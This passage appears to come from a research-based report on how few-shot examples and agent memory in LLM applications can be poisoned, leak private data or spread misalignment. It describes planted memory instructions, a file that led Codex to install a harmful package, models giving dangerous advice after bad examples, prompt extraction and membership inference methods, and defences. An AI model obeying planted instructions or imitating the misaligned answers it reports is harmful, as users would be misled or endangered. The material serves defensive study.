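Both agents saved false precedents more often than direct instructions but followed them less often. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a planted text affects a later session. For false precedents it is about 4% on OpenClaw and 26% on HERMES, compared with 8% and 37% for direct instructions. (Another kind of instruction, which takes effect when the user gives a common reply such as "yes", got into memory more often than either, 68% and 76% of the time.)

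The results differ more between the agents than between the attacks. HERMES saves memories more freely and loads them into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when it searches for one. The results come from a single model. In some tests, the researchers labelled the planted text as untrusted data and told the agent to treat it that way, which may have lowered the rates.

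Planting false facts can work much better on other systems. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used documents to plant false memories about a user, such as a preference for a particular brand. GPT-5.5 saved them up to 99.8% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far less vulnerable, at least at the saving step, where it stored only 15 of the 200 memories meant to change an agent's actions.

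These rates shouldn't be applied to few-shot examples. Pulipaka's documents contained wording designed to make the assistant save a memory, and the memories were claims about the user, which an assistant has good reason to act on. A few-shot example doesn't have much effect unless it resembles the new task. Some safeguards don't transfer either. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one proposed defence, which looks for odd reasoning among retrieved records, can't work on a memory of separate facts because facts contain no reasoning to compare.

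The path into memory does carry over. In both cases, the attacker needs only one successful write, and the effect can appear weeks later in a session the attacker had no part in. The record of where the text came from also tends to be lost when the agent saves it. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* quotes Idan Habler, a researcher at Cisco, who calls the mixing of untrusted data with trusted data "trust laundering".

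Example stores may be more vulnerable than fact memories in one respect, because they usually have to keep records whole so that the model can see each input next to its output. MemPoison found that memories which keep records whole were the most vulnerable, while summarising records or splitting them into separate facts diluted the planted text.

### Known cases

Attackers have already tried to plant instructions in real systems. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons to get free advertising. Clicking a button sends the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts, whether or not they worked, from 31 companies in 14 industries.

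A more hostile case came to light in October 2026. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the security company Forever Security found a file on a customer's computer with instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a harmful software package. Forever's software stopped the attempt, and nobody knows how the file got there. In the company's own tests, Codex followed the instructions more than 90% of the time. The file also made Codex change its settings so that every later session would run the attacker's command. The effect therefore lasted, like that of a poisoned memory, but the file contained instructions and no examples.

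In another case, researchers at Cisco found and disclosed a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The weakness has a fix. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) that security researchers are still the ones mainly demonstrating the technique and that attackers don't yet use it widely.

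There seems to be no public report of an attacker planting a few-shot example in a deployed application. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the result could easily look like an ordinary mistake. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some of the attacks looked normal at each step and became apparent only in later interactions. If the router sent a billing complaint to Returns, a support worker would probably just move it. To discover an attack, the firm would have to know which four examples were in that prompt and who submitted each one.

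## Can bad examples on one subject make a model behave badly on others?

A planted ticket about double charges mostly affects other tickets about double charges. In some models, however, bad examples on one narrow subject also lead to harmful answers to harmless questions on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this spread "emergent misalignment". A misaligned answer conflicts with human values, such as advice that could injure the person who asked for it.

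Researchers first saw the effect after fine-tuning. Betley, Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the security holes. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and argued that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the training data included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on security.

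Examples in a prompt at first seemed less dangerous. Betley and colleagues put up to 256 insecure-code examples in GPT-4o's prompt and found that they did not make the model behave badly on other subjects, according to *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026).

### From bad advice to bad answers elsewhere

Afonin and colleagues tried other kinds of examples on 11 models from four families: Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen. Three sets contained bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. In one example, a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education, and the answer recommends cryptocurrency instead. A fourth set paired false answers with questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong. The researchers removed 20 questions on matters such as heart attacks and drink-driving, presumably because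 a false answer to those could itself be dangerous.

After seeing the examples, the model answered one of 48 open-ended questions, such as a request for help with a hangover. The researchers left out any question from the same field as the bad advice, so a model that had just seen bad financial advice wasn't asked how to make money quickly. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned. As a control, the models also answered the questions without any examples.

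With 16 examples in the prompt, the rates of misaligned answers were as follows. (They come from the version published in July 2026, and an earlier preprint has different ones.)

| Model | Bad advice | False trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0% | 4.5% |
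| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0% | 0% |

The false trivia did about as much harm as the dangerous advice, and often slightly more. After only two examples, which gave false or misleading answers about why matadors wave red capes and how much of the brain people use, Gemini 3 Pro told a user who needed money to gamble their savings at a casino and join a pyramid scheme. Examples containing conspiracy theories raised the model's rate to 32.6%, while those containing logical absurdities, such as denying that all real numbers are real numbers, raised it to only 3.1%.

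### Why would the behaviour spread?

Bad examples could change what a model treats as harmful, or the model could still recognise harm but follow the pattern in its context despite its safety training. Afonin and colleagues think the second is more likely. They examined 264 samples of the reasoning that models write before answering, and found that 67% of those leading to misaligned answers mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. When a user with no training planned to try scuba equipment in the ocean, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that safety warnings would break the pattern of incorrect answers, then replied, "Nothing bad will happen." On another attempt at the same question, it prioritised safety in its reasoning and listed burst lungs and drowning among the dangers in its reply.

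The researchers tested the hypothesis by adding a short instruction at the start of the prompt. When the examples were false trivia, telling Gemini 3 Pro to prioritise safety cut its rate from 24.2% to 1.2%, and telling it to prioritise the context raised the rate to 41.2%. Telling Grok 4 to prioritise the context did not raise its rate.

These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. A model that follows instructions would respond in much the same way, whatever had caused the misalignment. The reasoning samples are also limited evidence, because what a model writes before an answer may not reflect what determined the answer.

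The Bayesian account of in-context learning suggests a compatible explanation. False answers about matadors fit both a narrow concept, "the trivia answers in this document are wrong", and a broad one, "this assistant gives bad answers". A model that assigns enough probability to the broad concept will apply it to every question.

There is some evidence that even true, harmless examples can make a model behave badly on other subjects. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave models ordinary facts about Hitler's life, such as his birth in Austria near the German border. After about ten of these, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. On a wider set of 38 questions, the score fell from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 was more resilient, and its scores on the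 five questions stayed around 70 to 80. The change was sudden, as in the personality experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, and was half complete after about six facts.

Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names had essentially no effect. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples must point to a character the model knows well from training. That would also explain why the conspiracy theories did more harm than the logical absurdities, since conspiracy theorists are a familiar type and people who deny that real numbers are real are not. (This last comparison is speculative, because nobody has tested it directly.)

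### Do larger or reasoning models resist it?

Afonin and colleagues conclude that larger models are typically more susceptible, but their results support only the weaker claim that size doesn't guarantee protection. Gemini 3 Pro did have higher rates than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but the sizes of the Gemini and Grok models are secret, and the trend doesn't hold across families. Qwen3 Max and both Kimi models have a trillion parameters or more, yet none of them exceeded 4%.

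The evidence on reasoning is better, because two of the models come in same-sized versions with and without it. With false trivia in the prompt, the reasoning version of Kimi K2 gave misaligned answers 3.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the non-reasoning version. For Qwen3 Next, the figures were 4.5% and 0%. With bad advice in the prompt, the differences were too small to be meaningful. Reasoning did not protect against misaligned answers in any of these comparisons and may have made them slightly more common.

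Using a model as the judge probably makes the rates too low. Two of the researchers independently graded 136 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge, GPT-4o, flagged at most one answer that they found acceptable, but it missed 9 of the 26 answers that one researcher considered misaligned and 11 of the 27 that the other did.

Insecure code remains an exception. Afonin and colleagues gave 64 insecure-code examples to two Gemini and two Qwen models, and none of the models gave misaligned answers. The same number of bad-advice examples produced misaligned answers up to 17% of the time. The format of the code examples probably explains the difference, since Qwen3 Max answered the hangover question with Python code after seeing programming examples.

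Fine-tuning experiments also support this. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content the same. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average as the advice versions. However, fine-tuning results may not fully apply to prompts. After fine-tuning, models behaved worst on questions that resembled the training data, but the researchers found no such pattern when they prompted the model to play an evil character.

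### Later models and more realistic prompts

Afonin and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also put all the examples in the first user message, whereas many applications present them as earlier turns of a conversation.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of bad advice and repeated the test with ten separate sets of examples on each subject. The model gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after bad financial advice and 32.3% after bad advice on extreme sports. The rates barely fell when they kept only the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, health and crime. Human graders who didn't know which examples the model had seen found similar rates.

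Results for other models varied widely. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after bad financial advice and 12.5% after false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 reached 6.2% after false beliefs but only 1.6% after the financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but Liu and colleagues tested these three only in a small screening round with 32 answers per condition. A model with a true rate of up to about 9% could still give no misaligned answers in a sample that small, so the screening rules out an effect as large as Gemini's but not one as large as Kimi's. The newest commercial models have not been tested.

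The researchers also showed Gemini the same eight pieces of financial advice in different forms:

| How the bad advice appeared in the prompt | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Worked examples, each with a question and answer | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| A log of an assistant's past answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
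| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

Harmful text causes the effect only if the prompt also presents it as behaviour to continue, as a few-shot prompt does. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the documents as good advice, telling the model to imitate them did no harm, so the harmful content is also necessary.

The rate was lower when the bad answers appeared as the assistant's own earlier turns, with no instruction to continue in the same way, than when they appeared as worked examples. It was at most 4.8% for Gemini and zero for Grok. An application that presents its examples as earlier turns may therefore face a lower risk than the headline figures.

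The effect of the number of examples is less clear. Afonin and colleagues found that misalignment generally increased with more examples. But in the Gemini 3.1 Pro tests, the rate stayed near 40% with two to eight pieces of bad financial advice and fell to 7.8% with 64, as the model refused more often. The decline was measured with only one set of examples, so it could be specific to that set.

### When a store fills with poor answers

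Emergent misalignment poses little risk in the ticket router itself, which can only reply with the name of a team. But suppose the firm adds a feature that drafts replies to customers, using past replies from support staff as examples. A few of those examples, written by careless staff rather than planted by an attacker, tell customers that a frayed cable is nothing to worry about.

A mixture of good and bad examples is much less harmful than a prompt full of bad ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of harmful answers fell from 24.2% when all the trivia answers were false to 7.9% when three-quarters were, and to 1.6% when half or a quarter were. With a quarter of the answers false, the three other models that Afonin and colleagues tested had rates between 0.4% and 1.3%. All four models still had higher rates than in the control without examples. A rate of 1% would matter in an application that sends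 10,000 replies a day, but the test questions gave models better opportunities to say something harmful than most customer questions do.

If the application retrieves examples by similarity, the careless replies will mostly appear together, in prompts about cables. A customer with a billing question would get billing examples, so the bad advice about cables would be unlikely to affect the answer. The main danger is then ordinary bad advice about cables. A fixed set of examples carries a greater risk of emergent misalignment, because the same few bad answers precede every question.

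Liu and colleagues tested retrieval from a collection of documents, half of them harmful. When they told Gemini to follow the behaviour in the retrieved documents, 18.8% of its answers to financial questions and 54.5% of its answers to sports questions were unsafe. On the full set of broader questions, the financial documents led to misalignment in only 4.5% of coherent answers, and the difference from when Gemini used the documents neutrally wasn't statistically significant.

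Careless human replies may also do less harm than the artificial bad advice in these experiments. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Nobody seems to have run a similar test with real support replies in a prompt.

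Agents that save records of their past tasks have a related problem, even when every record is harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build up experience solely from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful requests. All seven models complied more often than before on all three safety tests. On one test of web browsing, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. Padding the prompt to the same length without the saved experience had little effect, so the content of the experience seems to be responsible. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the fact that the records show an agent carrying out tasks and never declining one. Retrieving more records made GPT-4o less safe.

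*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent that condensed its past work into strategies over three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. This differs from emergent misalignment because the agent hadn't seen any bad examples and the requests were harmful. Other research has found that long runs of harmful examples can also weaken refusals.

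Good customer ratings can also teach an agent bad habits. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in which an action had earned good feedback in the past but was wrong for the new request. In one, a medical agent that had done well by reassuring users suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the harmful action in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote the histories by hand to expose the problem, so the figure doesn't show how often it would occur in practice. But a firm that fills its example store with the replies customers rated highest could, for example, teach its model to offer refunds that nobody asked for.

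Deleting a bad record may not be enough once an agent has used it, because the agent may have saved its own imitations of it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) also describes this problem. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a less visible version, in which an agent follows a faulty rule, saves a record of what it did, and later derives the same rule from that record. The paper reports links between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation, but doesn't claim to have proved it. In the reply-drafting application, a careless reply about cables could still affect new drafts after it was deleted, because the drafts that copied it would still be in the store.

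## Can users find out what the hidden examples contain?

People who write to the ticket router don't see the four past tickets in its prompt, but those tickets can still leak in three ways. The model may repeat part of an example in an answer without being asked. A user may get the model to reveal its prompt (prompt extraction). Or a user who already has a copy of a ticket may work out from the router's answers whether that ticket is among the examples (membership inference).

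### Examples copied from one tenant to another

Leaks between tenants often start with an ordinary improvement to a prompt, according to tianpan.co's *Tenancy Leaks Through Few-Shot Examples* (2026). A developer looks through requests that the application handled badly, adds a good one to the prompt with the right answer, sees the test scores rise and releases the new version. The example may contain a real ticket number, or the name of a company that the developer doesn't recognise as a customer. The application then includes that example in every tenant's requests.

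At that point the data is exposed, even if nobody attacks the application. The firm is using one tenant's data to serve all the others, perhaps in breach of its contracts, and only the model's behaviour keeps the other tenants from seeing it. That is weak protection, because a few-shot prompt encourages the model to imitate its examples. Miyaji and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o was copying table names from examples into new database queries. If the firm's reply-drafting feature did the same with people's names, a customer asking about a late kettle could receive a reply that mentions somebody else's order.

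A fixed example goes into every prompt, so even a very low rate of copying would matter. If the model repeated a private detail once in 100,000 replies, an application that sends 10,000 replies a day would leak it about once every ten days. A retrieved example appears in fewer prompts, but those prompts are about similar complaints, where copying is probably most likely.

tianpan.co names no company where this has happened and measures nothing, so its claim that models "often" lift names from examples is only an opinion. The underlying design flaw has better support. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when several users' records share one searchable memory, one user's query can retrieve another user's private records. The router's shared store does this by design.

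### Getting the model to reveal its prompt

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) measured how much an attacker could recover from such a shared memory. It tested two agents running on GPT-4o, one that answered clinicians' questions about health records and one that shopped online. Each had 200 past user queries in its memory and used the three or four most similar to each new query as examples. The attacker knew only what each agent was for and could only send it queries. With 30 attempts, the attacker recovered 50 of the health agent's stored queries and 26 of the shopping agent's.

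The 30 attempts brought only 55 and 27 different records into the two agents' prompts, and the models revealed nearly all of them to the attacker. The main limit on leakage was that similar queries kept retrieving the same records. Leakage therefore rose when the agents retrieved more records per request, and usually when the memory was larger. The health agent also sometimes revealed examples that its developers had written into the prompt, so fixed examples can leak this way too.

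GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer ones also reveal their prompts. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent try to extract the system prompts of 41 commercial models and reported success with all of them. But they usually had no genuine prompt to compare with, and counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts produced similar text. A model could in principle give a consistent but wrong account of its instructions.

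In one case, part of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the researchers did have the real text, and the extracted version closely matched its meaning but not its wording. An attacker extracting instructions mostly wants their meaning. But a loose paraphrase of a support ticket might leave out the customer's name and order number, so a method that works well for extracting instructions may not work as well for extracting private details from examples.

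### How researchers measure membership inference

Someone attempting membership inference starts with a list of candidate records. The attacker gives each one a score, based on how the application responds, and flags those that score above some threshold. Two rates describe the result:

```
true positive rate  = members flagged     ÷ all members
false positive rate = non-members flagged ÷ all non-members
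```

A member is a record that is among the hidden examples. Lowering the threshold catches more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. Researchers often summarise an attack's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

The AUC can hide how often an attack's flags are right, which is what matters most to an attacker. Suppose somebody has 10,000 old complaints, of which ten are in the router's store. An attack with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag six of the ten members and 999 other complaints, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. An attack with a true positive rate of only 20% but a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag two members and about ten other complaints. About one flag in six would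 be right, and the attacker would have a short list worth checking by other means. Most candidates are usually non-members, so an attack is dangerous mainly if it works at a low false positive rate.

Membership inference reveals less than extraction because the attacker must already have the record, or something close to it. The harm depends on what the examples contain. Learning that a complaint about boots is among the router's examples reveals very little. But if a tool for one disease uses clinical notes as examples, finding a patient's notes there reveals the diagnosis. A customer could also use membership inference to check whether a firm had put their complaint in its prompts without permission.

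### Early experiments with fixed and random examples

Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, compared the two main ways of adapting a model to private data. They put four examples at a time in the prompt of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and separately fine-tuned GPT-2 to about the same accuracy. The attacker could see the probability that the model gave to the correct label, which tended to be higher for a record in the prompt. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found the following share of members:

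| Task | Records in the prompt | Records used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 22.2% | 0.1% |
| Inferences from short texts | 27.2% | 5.1% |
| Film reviews | 13.7% | 0.2% |
| Types of question | 1.9% | 0.3% |

The prompted records were at least five times as easy to find as the fine-tuning records on every task. One likely reason is that fine-tuning needed more records to reach the same accuracy, from 16 to 5,536 depending on the task, so each had less influence on the answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair to prompting, because the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer of the model and a small classifier on top of it. Fine-tuning the whole model might have made its records easier to find. The figures for prompting also varied widely between prompts.

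The effect also appears in a newer model than GPT-2, which dates from 2019. *Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs* (2025) repeated the test on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters and found strong leakage when nothing protected the examples.

A developer can block this attack by not showing users probabilities. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses only the model's text to infer whether a record is in the prompt. One of its attacks gives the model the first few words of a record and measures how closely the completion matches the rest. Another works even when the application can only return a label from a fixed list. It measures how much contradictory evidence it takes to change the model's answer from the correct label, since it takes more when that answer is in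 the prompt.

With a single example in the prompt, the attack on labels was right about 97% of the time or better against LLaMA on news stories and encyclopedia entries, where guessing would be right half the time. Against GPT-3.5, their attacks reached about 80% on questions sorted by type. (Wen and colleagues report an "advantage", which is twice the accuracy above 50%, so their figure of 60% means an accuracy of 80%.)

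The attacks are less reliable when a prompt has several examples, as real prompts usually do. In one test with six examples, attack accuracy against GPT-3.5 was about 64% for the first example and 61% for the third. Examples in the middle of a prompt were often the hardest to detect. Newer versions of GPT-3.5 weren't consistently safer. Over about ten months, some updates weakened one attack while strengthening another.

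### Why retrieval raises the risk

In these experiments the examples were either fixed or drawn at random. Random selection gives a stored record some protection, because the record is rarely in the prompt. If the router drew four of its 1,000 tickets at random for each request, the chance that a particular ticket was among them would be

```
k / N = 4 / 1,000 = 0.4%
```

where k is the number of examples and N is the size of the store. An attacker would need about 173 requests for an even chance that the ticket had appeared in at least one prompt, and wouldn't know which one.

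Nearest-neighbour selection removes this protection because the attacker can effectively choose which record to test. If the attacker submits the ticket's own text, its embedding is identical to the stored one, so the similarity is 1 and the search almost always puts that ticket in the prompt. A paraphrase will usually work too.

*Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) tests how well an attacker can find out whether a particular example is stored in a document question answering application. Users submit a passage and a question about it. Each stored example contains a passage, a question and the answer, and the application retrieves the example whose passage is closest to the user's. The attacker already has the passage, question and correct answer of the example being tested, but can't see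 any probabilities, the prompt or how the search works.

Their simpler attack uses only the application's answers. Suppose a news article says near the end that a company paid a fine of $3 million. The attacker submits only the opening of the article and asks how large the fine was. If the article isn't in the store, the model lacks the information and should either decline to answer or get it wrong. If it is in the store, the search may find it from the opening alone and put the whole article, including the fine, in the prompt. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the article is in the store. The attacker repeats this with longer and longer openings, and gives the most weight to correct answers obtained with the shortest ones.

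The other attack tries to estimate the probabilities that the application hides. The attacker runs a small language model with a similar set-up and visible probabilities, and learns how the model's guesses at the next word of a passage relate to its confidence. The attacker then collects next-word guesses from the real application and uses that relationship to estimate the application's confidence. Higher confidence suggests that the passage is in the prompt. In the main tests, the attacker's model had only 160 million parameters.

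Kulkarni and colleagues built their example stores from three public collections: SQuAD, from Wikipedia (about 18,900 examples); SQuADShifts, from Wikipedia, newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews (about 4,600); and NewsQA, from CNN news stories (about 11,000). They ran every test question twice, once with its record in the store and once without. To make the test harder, they first had another model reword the attacker's copy of each passage by replacing words with synonyms and switching between active and passive sentences.

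The table shows the results for two sizes of Google's Gemma model, with one retrieved example in each prompt. "Found" is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Collection | Gemma model | Estimated confidence: AUC | Estimated confidence: found | Answers only: AUC | Answers only: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2B | 0.88 | 12.3% | 0.79 | 12.2% |
| SQuADShifts | 2B | 0.88 | 8.5% | 0.79 | 15.5% |
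| NewsQA | 2B | 0.89 | 16.6% | 0.89 | 26.5% |
| SQuAD | 7B | 0.88 | 25.6% | 0.56 | 2.0% |
| SQuADShifts | 7B | 0.90 | 19.7% | 0.57 | 2.3% |
| NewsQA | 7B | 0.90 | 63.9% | 0.54 | 3.7% |

On the smaller model, both attacks did far better than guessing, which would find 1% of members. The answers-only attack also worked on a third model, Pythia-1.4B, where it found between 7% and 36%, but on the larger Gemma model it did little better than chance. It did somewhat better with only the first tenth of each passage, reaching an AUC of 0.73 on SQuAD. The attack that estimates confidence did at least as well on the larger Gemma model as on the smaller model, and it found more members at the 1% false positive rate.

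Large models may not be safe from the answers-only attack. Seven billion parameters is still small, and nobody seems to have tried the attack on a current commercial model. The researchers used one example per prompt, and Wen and colleagues found that additional examples weaken this kind of attack.

The attacks also have practical limits. Testing a single record with each attack can take as many requests as the passage has words, although the first tenth of the passage was often enough for a fairly good result. The confidence attack works only if the user controls how the application lays out the text. An application that takes the passage and the question in separate boxes and combines them itself can make sure that the model predicts only answers, never the next word of the passage. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the attack was considerably weaker when it could use only the model's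 answers.

The same idea could work on the router if someone submitted the first few words of a ticket, too few to show its topic, and checked whether the router still picked the right team. But a random guess among four teams is right a quarter of the time, so a correct team is much weaker evidence than a correct sum of money.

Attackers who can add examples as well as send queries learn more. *TabPATE* (2026) tested models that make predictions from rows of a table, using other rows as examples. When an attacker could also insert rows, the strongest attack found 75.4% of members on average at a false positive rate of 1%, with an AUC of 0.96. These models don't process ordinary text, so the figure may not carry over to the router. Still, the result shows that tampering and leakage are related. A tenant's employee who can add tickets to the shared store may be better placed to learn which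 other tickets it contains.

### Combining answers from several prompts

Duan and colleagues proposed a defence in which the application sends the same request to the model several times, each time with different examples, and then averages the probabilities or takes a vote. Each example appears in only one prompt, so it has little influence on the combined result. With 50 prompts, the attack on GPT-2 did little better than guessing, and 16 prompts were enough to bring the average AUC below 0.55. Accuracy also improved, for example from 73% to 82% on news topics.

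Free-text answers are harder to put to a vote, because two correct answers may use different words. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore collected the most frequent words from the separate answers and had the model write a final answer from them. They tested this only against the answers-only attack, and gave the attacker exact copies of the stored passages. The share of members found on the 2B Gemma model, at a false positive rate of 1%, was:

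| Collection | One prompt | Two prompts | Five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 10.0% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| SQuADShifts | 10.8% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| NewsQA | 24.1% | 25.9% | 8.0% |

In five of these six tests, the defence cut leakage to between about a sixth and just under half of what it had been. It didn't help by this measure on NewsQA with two prompts, even though the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Using five prompts did help there, but it takes six model calls per question, including the one that writes the final answer. The results don't show whether the answers got better or worse. Voting also provides no guarantee against a cleverer attack, whereas differential privacy would put a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the output.

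### Removing names, refusing requests and limiting answers

A firm could also try simpler protections. The most obvious is to remove names, addresses and order numbers before a ticket enters the store. This addresses the most harmful kind of repetition, because the model can't repeat a name that isn't in its prompt. But it is easy to miss details that identify a company, such as an internal product code or an unusual way of working, because the developer checking the ticket may not recognise them.

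Removing names probably does much less against membership inference. None of these experiments tested this directly, but Kulkarni and colleagues ran a similar test, in which rewording made the stored text differ from the attacker's copy. On the 2B Gemma model, the AUC of the answers-only attack fell from 0.87 with exact copies to 0.79 with reworded ones on both SQuAD and SQuADShifts, and hardly changed on NewsQA. Removing a name usually changes less of a ticket's text than rewording does, so the search would probably still find the ticket. The attacker also doesn't need the name if they already know who wrote the complaint.

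Developers can also tell the model not to reveal its prompt. In a test on four leading models, Zheng and colleagues found that a plain instruction reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%, while one that described the known types of attack reduced it by 18.4%. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that an instruction to refuse weakened several attacks, but none of those attacks was designed to get round a defence. The instruction is worth including because it is easy to add and may stop a curious customer, but it won't reliably stop a determined attacker.

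Telling the model not to reveal its examples also does little against membership inference, because the attacker does not have to ask about the prompt. Wen and colleagues added an instruction not to mention or hint at any examples. In one set of tests, it stopped the model from saying that it had seen a record before. But it hardly affected the attack on labels, and it sometimes raised the success rate of the attack that has the model complete a record from its first words.

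Current models can leak a secret even when they refuse to reveal it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models that had been given a secret number and told to protect it. All eight refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then gave them harmless tasks and trained a small model to infer the number from their answers. The small model recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude. More capable models tended to leak more, although two of the eight leaked nothing useful about secrets of four digits or more.

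The researchers think that a model avoids writing the number it has to protect, and that its absence reveals the number. A longer confidentiality instruction made the leak worse. Their method identified 64% of the digits Claude was told to protect under a detailed policy, but only 5% under a one-line instruction, which is no better than guessing. The prompt had specifically told the model to protect these secrets, and a general instruction to be discreet didn't produce the effect, so the result doesn't show that ordinary few-shot examples leak in this way. But it is a reason not to list private details in a prompt and tell the model to hide them.

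Limiting what the application can return is more effective against repetition and extraction. If software outside the model rejects anything except the four team names, no answer can contain a customer's name. The router would also have to stop returning the sentence of reasoning that Anthropic's version includes. A feature that drafts replies can't be limited to a short list of answers, but a second model could rewrite each draft. Wen and colleagues found that this weakened the attack that relies on completing a record. Rewriting can't disguise a one-word label, though, and their attack on labels works on that kind of output.

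Combining protections worked better than using any one alone. Wen and colleagues replaced the examples with artificial ones made under differential privacy, added the instruction not to mention examples, and rewrote the output. Together, these lowered the accuracy of their strongest attack from about 80% to 56%. But most of the artificial examples were close to gibberish, so they may not have been much use as examples.

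A low cap on answer length makes it harder to get a long passage out of the model. But the confidence attack needs only one word at a time, so Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that applications should also refuse requests for one-word answers. Their other suggestions are to check whether a submitted passage breaks off in the middle, and to compare the answer with one the model gives without the examples. If the model can answer only when it has the examples, the information probably came from them.

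How much people can learn about the examples also depends on whether they see the router's answer. A member of the public could at best guess the router's choice of team from who replies. A tenant's employee sees the team for every ticket and can submit as many test tickets as the form allows. The firm's own customers are therefore best placed to study the router's examples, and some of them may be competitors.

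That is a good reason to give each tenant a separate store. One tenant's tickets would then never enter another's prompts, so the other tenant's queries could not reveal them. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* likewise notes that separating users would limit its attack, which assumed a shared memory. The drawback is that a small or new tenant would have few tickets to use as examples.

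Keeping tenants' examples separate doesn't protect them from everyone, particularly if the application is an agent that uses outside tools. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies one of those tools and never sends the agent a query. Each user has a separate memory, but the agent passes information from it to the tool while working for that user. The attack recovered up to 80% of the stored records when users could trigger it any number of times, and 47% when they triggered it only 20 times.

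## Can differential privacy protect the examples without losing their benefit?

Combining answers from several prompts, as Duan and Kulkarni did, makes membership inference harder but doesn't guarantee privacy. Differential privacy guarantees a stated limit on how much any single record can change the application's answers. The application enforces this limit by adding random noise to its answers, which sometimes makes them wrong.

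### What the guarantee allows

Take two example stores, D and D′, that differ in a single record. M is the whole application, including its randomness, and S is any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of stores and every S,

```
Pr[M(D) is in S]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ
```

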